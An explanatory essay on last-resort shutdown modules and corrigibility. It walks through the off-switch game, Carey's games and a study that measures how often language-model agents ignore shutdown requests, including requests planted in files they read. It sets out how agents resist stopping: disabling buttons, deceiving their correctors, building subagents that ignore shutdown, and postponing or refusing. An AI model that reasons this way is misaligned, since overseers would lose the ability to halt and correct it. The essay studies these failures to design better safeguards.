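# Shutdown modules as a last resort: overriding an AI system whose specification is wrong

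## What a last-resort shutdown module is and what it must do

A last-resort shutdown module is a small component of an AI system that detects a shutdown command and forces the system to stop. It is separate from the parts of the system that form beliefs and choose actions, so that it can still work when those parts contain large errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) sets out the design goal in a few sentences near the end. It describes what a module would have to do and what the rest of the system would have to be like for the module to survive inside it, but Carey did not build one.

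A shutdown module is an ordinary engineering precaution. Designers of an advanced AI system should allow for mistakes in its first version, and they need a way to stop the system when a mistake shows. If the system stops only when it concludes that stopping is a good idea, the shutdown depends on the system's beliefs and goals. A mistake in those beliefs or goals could then make the shutdown fail when it is needed.

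### A warehouse robot with a sign error

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries parcels from shelves to a loading dock. The robot is an *agent* because it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, say +1 for a parcel that arrives intact and −10 for a parcel the robot crushes, and the robot picks the actions it expects to bring the largest total. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it has before observing anything, such as the probability that a shelf is overloaded or that a person waving in the aisle is a supervisor. Its *action set* lists what it can do (drive, lift, lower, slow down, stop). The *specification* is all of this, plus anything else the designers put in to determine the robot's behaviour, and an error anywhere in it is a *misspecification*.

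Now a programmer leaves out the minus sign. A crushed parcel scores +10, ten times as much as a delivered one, and the robot starts crushing parcels. Its cameras, motors and planning software all work perfectly, so it crushes more parcels than a robot that planned badly would.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accident of this kind. While reorganising the code that trained a language model on human ratings, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped a penalty term, and the model kept writing natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that something like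 Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker halt the production line, could have prevented the accident.

That model did nothing to keep itself running, so unplugging it would have been enough. An agent that can foresee someone trying to unplug it is a harder case.

### Why an agent may resist a stop

Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its builders take special precautions. If playing chess is its only goal, it will rate any action that lets someone switch it off very low, because it can't play chess while it is off. In the transcript of a talk on the same paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that the reasoning holds whatever the system's goal or technology.

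Suppose the warehouse robot expects to crush four more parcels before its shift ends, for 40 points. If it shuts down now, it earns nothing more, so it maximizes its expected reward by continuing to run. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that if an agent earns nothing after it switches off, and continuing has an expected value above zero, switching off is never optimal. The agent does not need to fear death or want to survive for this to hold. The sign error is not necessary either, because a correctly specified robot that expects forty intact deliveries also expects 40 points. But a correctly specified robot that expected to lose more points from crushed parcels than it earned from deliveries would get a higher reward by shutting down.

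Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that knowing about the mistake does not make an agent accept correction. If the warehouse robot read its own design documents and found the missing minus sign, it would still judge the proposed repair by its current reward function, under which the repair would be a disaster. An agent in this position has a reason to deceive the people who might correct it. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to give a simple agent a working off button. The difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building another agent without a button.

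Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, noted with some exasperation that very smart people kept disputing an argument his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with: survival helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals will avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises an objection that deserves a proper answer. He accepts the premise for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. An agent may have many goals, and staying on may serve one but damage another, such as respect for what people want. Whether the agent avoids shutdown then depends on all its goals and how much each one weighs.

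If the warehouse robot also earns 100 points for stopping when a supervisor asks, and the rest of its shift is worth 40, it stops. If the bonus were 10 points, it would carry on. Survival is useful for crushing parcels in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't determine whether the robot stops.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it would be hard to shut down an agent on the brink of causing an existential catastrophe. He further replies that such a catastrophe would wreck many goals, including the agent's own. He also thinks that agents that sometimes fail to do what people want are far from being so indifferent that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as his dog does not always obey him but will not eat him.

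This seems right as a criticism of the general inference, because nobody can show from the usefulness of survival alone that a given agent will resist. But the weight an agent places on human wishes is part of its specification, and a last-resort module exists for the times when the specification is wrong. If the programmer who dropped the first minus sign also typed 10 instead of 100 for that weight, the robot keeps running. To justify the module, the designer only has to believe that some misspecified agents would resist, and that she cannot be sure in advance that hers is not one of them.

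### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

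For the narrower case of an agent with a shutdown button, they list five requirements on its utility function (which plays the same part here as the reward function):

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
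5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The ban on causing a press guards against an agent that does harm to get itself shut down. The robot with the 100-point bonus, for example, can earn 40 points by working or 100 by getting a supervisor to stop it, which it could do by driving into a shelf in front of the supervisor. Soares and colleagues warn of this kind of behaviour. Thorstad leaves the ban out of his own version of the problem, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

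A different worry is that shutting down a robot may not stop its subagents, the programs it has created. Suppose the robot writes a program to run the conveyor belts, and the program doesn't respond to shutdown commands. Stopping the robot then leaves the belts running, perhaps feeding parcels into a compactor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a larger version, in which suspending activity and powering down works on many simple systems but fails on a powerful one that has already built and launched copies of itself. More recent statements of the shutdown problem tend to be shorter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces the shutdown mechanism, and it works effectively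 the rest of the time. The list has no separate requirement for subagents, which is a significant omission if agents will write and launch other programs.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five of their requirements. They also saw a conflict between the last two. Making the conveyor program obey shutdown commands takes time that the robot could spend on parcels, and the requirements don't specify how much time the robot should give up.

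### Carey's mechanism of last resort

Carey writes that Soares and colleagues "seem to want" a shutdown button for cases where a system has observed a programmer's suggestion and refused it, and the programmers believe the system is malfunctioning. He is right to hedge, because Soares and colleagues said they were studying the button as a small model of corrigibility and did not expect to attach one to a real agent. The idea of an actual device comes more from Carey than from them.

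He grants that some part of the system must work correctly for any button to work. He objects to a button that works only if the rest of the specification has no critical errors, and he names three places where such an error might be. The warehouse robot can have errors in all three.

- *The reward function.* This is the missing minus sign.

- *The prior.* Suppose the robot starts with probability zero that a supervisor's instruction reveals anything about what the company wants. No amount of evidence raises a probability of zero, so the supervisor can shout all day and the robot will learn nothing from it.

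- *The way the system categorises actions.* Suppose the software files "slow down" and "stop" as a single action and always carries it out by slowing down. When a supervisor orders a stop, the robot slows down and records that it has obeyed. Carey gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which the system predicts its human's choices with what it takes to be perfect accuracy and could go on ignoring orders to shut down for ever.

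The remedy he proposes is a module with code small and simple enough that engineers could ideally *verify* it, that is, prove mathematically that it meets a precisely stated requirement. He was writing about *value learning*, a design in which the agent is uncertain what humans want and infers it from their behaviour, and he asked for a value-learning system with three properties:

1. A small verified module that watches for shutdown commands can override the system's actions.
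2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. It has some small incentive to keep the module.

All of this has to hold "even under a broad range of cases" in which the reward function, the prior, the set of available actions and so on are wrong.

For Soares and colleagues, an override is not enough; the agent must also have no reason to look for a way around it. They think it unwise to build an agent that has reasons to resist its makers and then rely on restraints, because a clever enough agent may get around restraints that looked solid. They point out that nobody fixes a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. In his talk, Omohundro likewise expected a capable system to treat software barriers against self-modification as problems to solve. In Carey's small worked games, an enforced shutdown rescues the outcome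 only until the agent finds a route on which nobody can trigger it.

The agent needs a small incentive to keep the module because, if it were merely indifferent, any slight benefit could lead it to remove the module. Suppose the module is a circuit board that a robot could use as a spare part. If the robot is otherwise indifferent, a gain of a hundredth of a point is enough for it to pull the board out. A slight reward for leaving the board in place would outweigh that gain. The reward should stay slight because, as Soares and colleagues observe, an agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources to repeatedly check that it could still shut down.

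The three properties are not equally hard to secure. Whether the override works depends largely on one small program and its connection to the machine. The other two properties depend on the agent's incentives, which come from the reward function and the prior, either of which may be wrong. Adding a reward for keeping the module creates another place for an error, such as a dropped minus sign. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a system that meets all three, but he did not construct one.

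### Commands, requests and what the module leaves to people

Much of the writing on shutdown concerns requests. A *shutdown request* is a message asking the agent to stop, which the agent can obey or refuse. Thorstad's whole discussion is about requests, and so are most tests on current models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests into recorded work sessions and let each model choose whether to stop, postpone or refuse. None of the seven models complied fully. A *shutdown command* is a signal that the module enforces, whatever the agent decides. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls for the same kind of control through "incorruptible interventions" that bypass an agent's reasoning core. A supervisor would naturally try a request first and use the command only if the request failed, so evidence that an agent usually honours requests cannot show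 that the module works.

The module does not repair the agent's goals. After a shutdown, the warehouse robot still has its faulty reward function, and if someone restarts it without restoring the minus sign, it will go back to crushing parcels.

The module stops the robot only when a person commands it to, and does not judge whether the robot is behaving well. This keeps the module simple, but it also means that someone must be available to give the command. An Andon cord would not have helped with the language model whose reward was flipped if everyone allowed to pull it had been asleep. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 remark by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that a learning machine works so much faster than a human being that the two do not work together easily. They also raise the opposite danger. If an AI system managed a city's electricity grid and one person could order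 it to shut down, that person's mistake might kill people.

The designers also have to decide in advance what counts as stopping. Critch and Krueger suggest a definition of safe shutdown that would fit many kinds of system, which is that it leaves things in a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. Cutting the power will often achieve that, but Soares and colleagues describe an agent halfway through constructing a building, where stopping the heavy machinery immediately could endanger people nearby and an orderly dismantling could keep parts of the agent running for days. The warehouse robot has the same problem on a smaller scale if the command arrives while it is holding a loaded pallet above someone.

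## Why an agent that decides for itself whether to obey is not enough

A shutdown module would be unnecessary if the agent always stopped when a person had good reason to stop it. Value learning tries to build such an agent. An agent that infers what a person wants from her behaviour can treat her move towards the off switch as evidence of what she wants. This provably works under certain assumptions, but a last resort is for cases where one of them has failed, so it matters which assumptions the proof needs and how badly the agent behaves without them.

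### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to the human. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot's goal is to get as much for her as it can. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass her, which yields U.
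- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting then yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The robot doesn't know U yet, so it values waiting at E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of U, weighted by the robot's probabilities. If it doesn't wait, it can either act, which it values at E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every value of U.

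Suppose the warehouse robot is deciding whether to move a storage rack. It assigns probability 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −10, since the rack might topple. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the robot whenever the rack would topple.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting. It strictly gains if it assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good. Waiting is attractive because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act.

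### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the human does this 1% of the time, whether the right choice is to allow the action or to stop it. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 10 = 5.9, still far more than the 2 the robot expects from acting immediately. The robot would keep waiting until her error rate reached 40%, which is also the probability it gives to the rack toppling. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting waits only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability it gives to being wrong itself.

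Suppose a programmer's mistake leaves the robot certain that U is +10. Acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the robot bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that when a robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

The robot can be certain about the rack and still be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) starts the game with Nature drawing U, the value of the robot's action to the human, but nothing in the real world forces the robot's beliefs to match Nature's probabilities. If U is −10 and the robot acts without waiting for the human, she loses 10 points. Had it waited, she would have lost a tenth of a point on average.

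Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the case where the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Their human errs more often when less is at stake. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with U, so it roughly measures how well she chooses. C is the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it equally often but at random. Waiting is better only if the first term is larger, which requires the robot to have real doubt and her to have good judgement.

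A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it extremely doubtful, but this would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and that extra doubt reduces this value more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also didn't think every human should have the final say. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch.

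A machine can refuse to obey even when it isn't wildly overconfident and the person giving the order isn't a toddler. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about what the hotel is worth to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so booking outright has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that she approves, and in those cases the hotel is worth 45 on average, so asking has an expected value of 40.5.

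Asking gains Rob only half a point, so even a small risk of a misleading answer can cancel the benefit. If Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really wants with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. Her answer might be wrong because the line is noisy or because she is lying, perhaps to herself. One can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

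Rob may still benefit from listening to Alice. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and Alice refuses. Rob now thinks there is roughly a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, a gain of 45 points, and an 84% chance that she would dislike it, an average loss of 5. The expected value of booking is still nearly 3 points higher than that of not booking. An agent can therefore benefit from learning whether people want to stop it, yet carry on when they say they do.

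Neth accepts that Rob's refusal is sensible if his prior is reasonable, since people do give misleading answers and the refusal follows from what Rob believes. But value learning was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, and now they need a correct prior over human preferences, which is presumably just as hard to write down. With a strange prior, the same calculation could lead an agent to carry out, without asking anyone, a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

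Neth also doubts that agents will always want information. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can prefer not to hear evidence that might mislead it. So can an agent that suspects it will update its beliefs incorrectly, and any agent with limited computing power has grounds for that suspicion. This seems less worrying than the hotel example, because it shows only that such agents can rationally refuse information, not that they would do so often.

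### When the human knows less than the agent

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows, and U besides. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and kept the human perfectly rational. In their main example she wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code yields these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

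| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. They then get +3 and −1 from the legacy cases, +5 from modern code on version 2.0, and 0 from modern code on version 1.0, where she refuses. The average is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. So a correctly specified assistant that shares her goals will sometimes act without asking her.

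Giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant more willing to wait for her decision. In a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the assistant always waits when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking. The extra information allows a better division of labour, in which the assistant waits less. Garber and colleagues found the same with messages. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without doing worse. But if the set of messages is limited, adding one more can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

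The human is better off in all these cases by construction, but Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff table may leave out things she cares about. Suppose the −1 in the table should have been −100, because legacy code wipes the backups on her machine. If the assistant asked while she was on version 2.0, she would refuse. Instead it runs legacy code without asking, because that is the best choice under its faulty table, and she has no chance to prevent the loss. Garber and colleagues needed only one example for each result, and they don't know how common games like theirs are outside their paper.

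They also assume that the game lasts one round and that asking has no downside. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a working assistant. Rob gained half a point by asking, so if answering him takes time that Alice values at more than half a point, he should book without asking. A robot that asked before lifting each parcel would be safe, but it would take up so much of people's time that it would be nearly useless.

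When there are many rounds, a robot that shuts down also loses all its later chances to be useful. Suppose it proposes a route through the warehouse in the first of a hundred rounds and the supervisor orders it to switch off. If she only disliked the route, the robot can do better for her by ignoring the order, standing idle and proposing another route in round two. Giving her a third answer, "wait", largely fixes this, because an order to switch off then means that she wants the robot off. Even without that answer, the disobedience is fairly harmless because the robot drops the plan she objected to, and it would be reasonable to accept that much disobedience from an agent with a correct specification.

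### Carey's two games

Carey's games show what a value learner does when its specification is wrong. The first game has no off switch. The agent starts by choosing between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and a risky action, which gives no reward itself but leads to a state where every action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes what the human wants. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Before the agent chooses, she orders it to take one of the two actions.

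Without an order, a correctly built agent would expect the risky action to yield 2 − 26 = −24, so it would choose the safe one. Her orders let it do better. If θ is 0, she orders the risky action, the agent infers that θ is probably 0, and she gets 2. If θ is 1, she orders the safe action and gets 1.

In 10% of cases, though, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the agent's reward function is 2 + 52θ. The agent does not account for this possibility. It calculates that the risky action gives a reward of 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. If θ is 1, she loses 50.

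The agent is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but the uncertainty doesn't help it. Its faulty reward function implies that a sensible human would want the risky action for either value of θ, so an order to play safe gives it no information about θ. It can only attribute the order to human error, to which it assigns a probability of less than 1% in Carey's example.

The best outcomes the human can hope for are these:

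| Agent's reward function | θ | Probability | Payoff to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | −50 |

The last row contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected value. The other three contribute 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 1.45, so the total is −1.05. She has no strategy that brings the total above zero, because her orders make no difference in the last row.

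In the second game, Carey makes the state after the risky action a *button state*, in which the agent can shut down for a reward of 0. The human can now order a shutdown after the agent has taken the risky action but before it does any harm.

The faulty agent compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for carrying on, so it carries on. The new option adds nothing when the agent is correct, because the human could already get 2 or 1 from that agent. Every row of the table therefore stays the same. The game becomes worth playing only if the agent has to obey the shutdown order instead of deciding for itself.

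The negative total depends on Carey's numbers, and the average would be positive if fewer than about 6% of agents had the fault. But a faulty agent ignores the order however rare faulty agents are. Carey adds that an error in the prior would cause the same problem with only trivial changes to the games.

### Can the agent notice that its model is wrong?

Carey adapted his games from a model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which argues partly in the opposite direction. In each round of the model, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The action's value to her is a weighted sum of its features, which for a warehouse might be speed, noise and parcels moved. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders.

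"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that computes the posterior mean of the reward weights (their average according to its beliefs after seeing all the human's orders so far) and takes the action that scores best with those weights. It proves that the second robot never does worse in expectation, in any round. The ordered action is always one of that robot's options, and its beliefs already take the order into account, so it departs from the order only if another action has a higher expected reward. It ends up obeying every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human isn't, a robot that always obeys gives up some value.

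Carey objects that the theorem holds only if the robot's beliefs about the weights are correct given the evidence. An agent with a wrong reward function or a wrong prior computes the wrong expected reward, so it can do harm when it disobeys. Milli and colleagues themselves thought it almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences would be incorrect, and they simulated robots that lacked some of the features the human cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Robots with irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did better than blind obedience.

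A wrong set of features can make an order impossible to follow. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, each described by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action scores zero whatever the weights are, and one of the other two scores more than zero unless the weights exactly cancel. The robot will therefore never choose the middle action, however often the human orders it. If that action is stopping, the robot cannot conclude that the human wants it to stop.

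Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the robot does whatever the human orders for an initial "burn-in" period. After each order, the robot works out which feature weights would make that single order most likely, then checks whether a robot with those weights would have picked the same action. If its list of features is adequate, the actions should nearly always match. If the rate of agreement falls noticeably below 100%, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. They call combining an obedient policy with an independent one *policy mixing*. In their simulations, with a burn-in of ten orders, the check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others.

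This precaution is sensible and would catch some errors, but Carey's counterexample is an agent that passes the check perfectly. Like the warehouse robot that confused "stop" with "slow down", it treats two actions as the same and always performs the worse one. Throughout the burn-in, the human orders the better action, and the agent records that she ordered the one action it knows about, as it predicted. After ten rounds of agreement, it stops deferring and performs the worse action for ever. The losses have no limit, and if the better action is shutting down, the agent never shuts down.

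The check fails because it compares her orders with the agent's predictions only after the agent has sorted both into its own faulty categories. Permanent obedience would not have helped either, because an agent that always performs the worse action when it selects that entry will also do so when trying to follow an order. Carey doesn't press this point, but it follows from his description, so a reliable stop cannot depend on the agent's own list of actions.

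### Every method fails if someone builds it wrongly

Defenders of value learning can fairly reply to Carey that any safety method fails if its builders get it wrong, and that a shutdown module with a bug in it may not shut anything down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not claim to have dealt with a wrong specification, and listed it as a subject for future work. Carey's games do not refute their theorems, and he grants that they apply if the prior and the reward function are free of errors.

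The main disagreement is over how much has to be right for a shutdown to work. A shutdown module would need much less to be right than an agent that decides for itself whether to obey. For the theorems to apply to such an agent in practice, Carey argues, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute with every possible world and set of values, so programmers would use shortcuts. These would all have to be free of bugs and leave the agent able to learn whatever turned out to be important later.

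Better-chosen doubt could narrow the gap. Suppose Carey's faulty agent sees a 10% chance that its plus should be a minus, and humans err 1% of the time. A wrong sign then explains an order to shut down much better than human error does. The agent's estimate of what it would get by continuing falls to about −38, so it chooses to shut down. This is a strong argument for value learning, and it fits Milli and colleagues' finding that a robot with too many features is safer than one with too few.

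But the agent could doubt the sign only because somebody had thought of it. An agent can only doubt what its designers have given it a way to represent, and the agent that represents two actions as the same can't consider that they might differ. Designers can and should add to the list of things the agent is unsure about, but they can't add mistakes they haven't thought of, and a module of last resort has to work for those too.

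## Whether current models stop when asked

The agents in Carey's games are defined by a few lines of mathematics. Most AI agents that companies now use are language models, which are programs that produce text, connected to software that runs some of that text as commands. Researchers can measure whether such an agent stops when asked by interrupting it during a task and recording what it does next.

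### Interrupting a recorded task

Biyani and colleagues make each ShutdownMod test by cutting a recorded work session short, adding a shutdown request and asking the model being tested for its next move. The recording doesn't have to come from that model, so almost any record of an agent at work can become a test. Researchers can therefore keep making new tests that were not in any model's training data.

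Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software for the agent to repair. Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks that the agent does by typing commands into a terminal. SWE-chat contains recorded sessions in which software developers worked with a coding assistant. The researchers tested seven models with six wordings of the request to stop, at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

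All six wordings order the agent to stop. One gives no reason, and the other five each give a different one: an emergency halt requested by a human overseer, a system failure that needs the agent's computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, or a token budget (an allowance of text to read and write) that is 95% used up.

A model that finds an order to stop in the middle of its work can't be sure that its operator wrote the order. Biyani and colleagues therefore had the controller, a program outside the model, sign each request with a cryptographic key. The model's instructions specified in advance which key to expect, and the model could have the controller check the signature before deciding whether to stop.

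A reply counted as non-compliant if the model gave the command to postpone or refuse, or proposed more work on the task. The researchers never ran the proposed work, so there was no running program to shut down.

### How often the models failed to stop

Across the seven models, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any single collection, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but only 0.9% on SWE-bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 8.5% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every collection.

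The wording of the request greatly affected how often some models complied. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen did not comply with 27.5% of the requests that mentioned a system failure and 2.3% of those that cancelled the task. Cancellation requests had the lowest average non-compliance rate on all three collections, perhaps because they leave the agent nothing to finish. But the wordings differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

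The timing of the request also mattered, but not consistently. On SWE-bench, the average rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and more replies near the end claimed that the work was almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

These rates leave out replies that contained neither a valid decision nor any work on the task, usually because they were empty or in the wrong format. Biyani and colleagues counted these replies separately. On Terminal-Bench they made up 6.0% of the total, so the models registered a stop only 90.3% of the time. An operator who needed the agent to stop would care about the other 9.7%, whatever the cause.

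### Requests without a signature

Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests as plain text, with no signature for the model to check. Reported non-compliance on Terminal-Bench then rose to 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi K3 and 23.0% for Fable 5. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this time replies with no valid decision counted as non-compliant. A fairer comparison uses the share of replies that registered no stop, for whatever reason. The first two columns of figures below give that share on Terminal-Bench:

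| Model | No stop, with signature check | No stop, without it | Stops on 32 planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the signature, but the seventh, DeepSeek, stopped much less often. Most of its failures with the check were replies with no valid decision, so it may have had trouble with the more complicated reply format.

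Testing only one wording can be misleading. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a bare, unsigned order to stop on SWE-bench. Fifteen failed to stop in 10% of tests or fewer, and seven of them, including Fable 5, always stopped. Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of tests, and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%. But on Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of the tests that used the token-budget warning, also unsigned.

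The last column of the table concerns the opposite failure, in which an agent stops when it shouldn't. Biyani and colleagues planted shutdown requests in files and database results that the models read while working. If an agent obeys these requests, anyone who can edit a file it reads can stop it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of the 32 planted requests, and Qwen stopped on none.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check where a request comes from, models can avoid obeying planted requests only by ignoring more real ones, and vice versa. The table mostly fits this, since the models that stopped most readily on planted requests were also among the most obedient to real ones. But all the planted requests used the overseer's emergency halt, while the other columns average over six wordings. When that halt arrived unsigned in an ordinary message to the model, five of the seven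 models obeyed it every time and Qwen obeyed it 82% of the time. Fable 5 obeyed it 96% of the time but stopped for only one of the 32 planted requests.

So the trade-off is weaker than it looks, and at least one model can handle both real and planted requests well without a signature, presumably by considering where the request appears. However, the samples are small. Each model received only 50 real requests with this wording, and 20 of the 32 planted requests were in code files. An attacker could also write a more convincing request than these researchers did.

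Models did not always stop after the controller confirmed the signature. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. But it confirmed the signature in about three quarters of all SWE-chat tests, so non-compliance was less common after confirmation than without it. Qwen's non-compliance there was 5.4% after a confirmed signature and 12.3% otherwise. On Terminal-Bench the gap was much larger, at 1.8% and 28.7%. But the models chose when to check, so a model already inclined to stop may also have been more inclined to check.

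### The reasons the models gave

Biyani and colleagues used another language model to sort the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of these replies called the request suspicious and 22.0% gave the task priority. On SWE-bench, 14.4% claimed that the work was nearly finished, but more than half gave no reason. Some replies treated the request as a deadline. After the token-budget warning, for example, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its repair quickly before the budget ran out.

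On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the sorted replies accepted the request but used the command to postpone. The share was 46.2% for the bare order to stop. Qwen produced most of the non-compliance with that order, at a rate of 18.2%, one of the higher rates in the study. Much of this non-compliance seems to come from confusion over which command to use.

The models' stated reasons don't establish why they kept going, because a model that continued for some other reason could have written the same explanation. Their behaviour also sometimes fits the explanation badly. Qwen wrote most of the Terminal-Bench replies that called the request suspicious, yet few of those replies used the signature check, which would have settled whether the request was genuine.

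The models may also have behaved differently because the situation looked like a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same judges gave 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to them as real work. The models under test may have seen things differently from the judges, but the low rates on SWE-bench come from tests that were easy to recognise.

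### How much depends on the instructions

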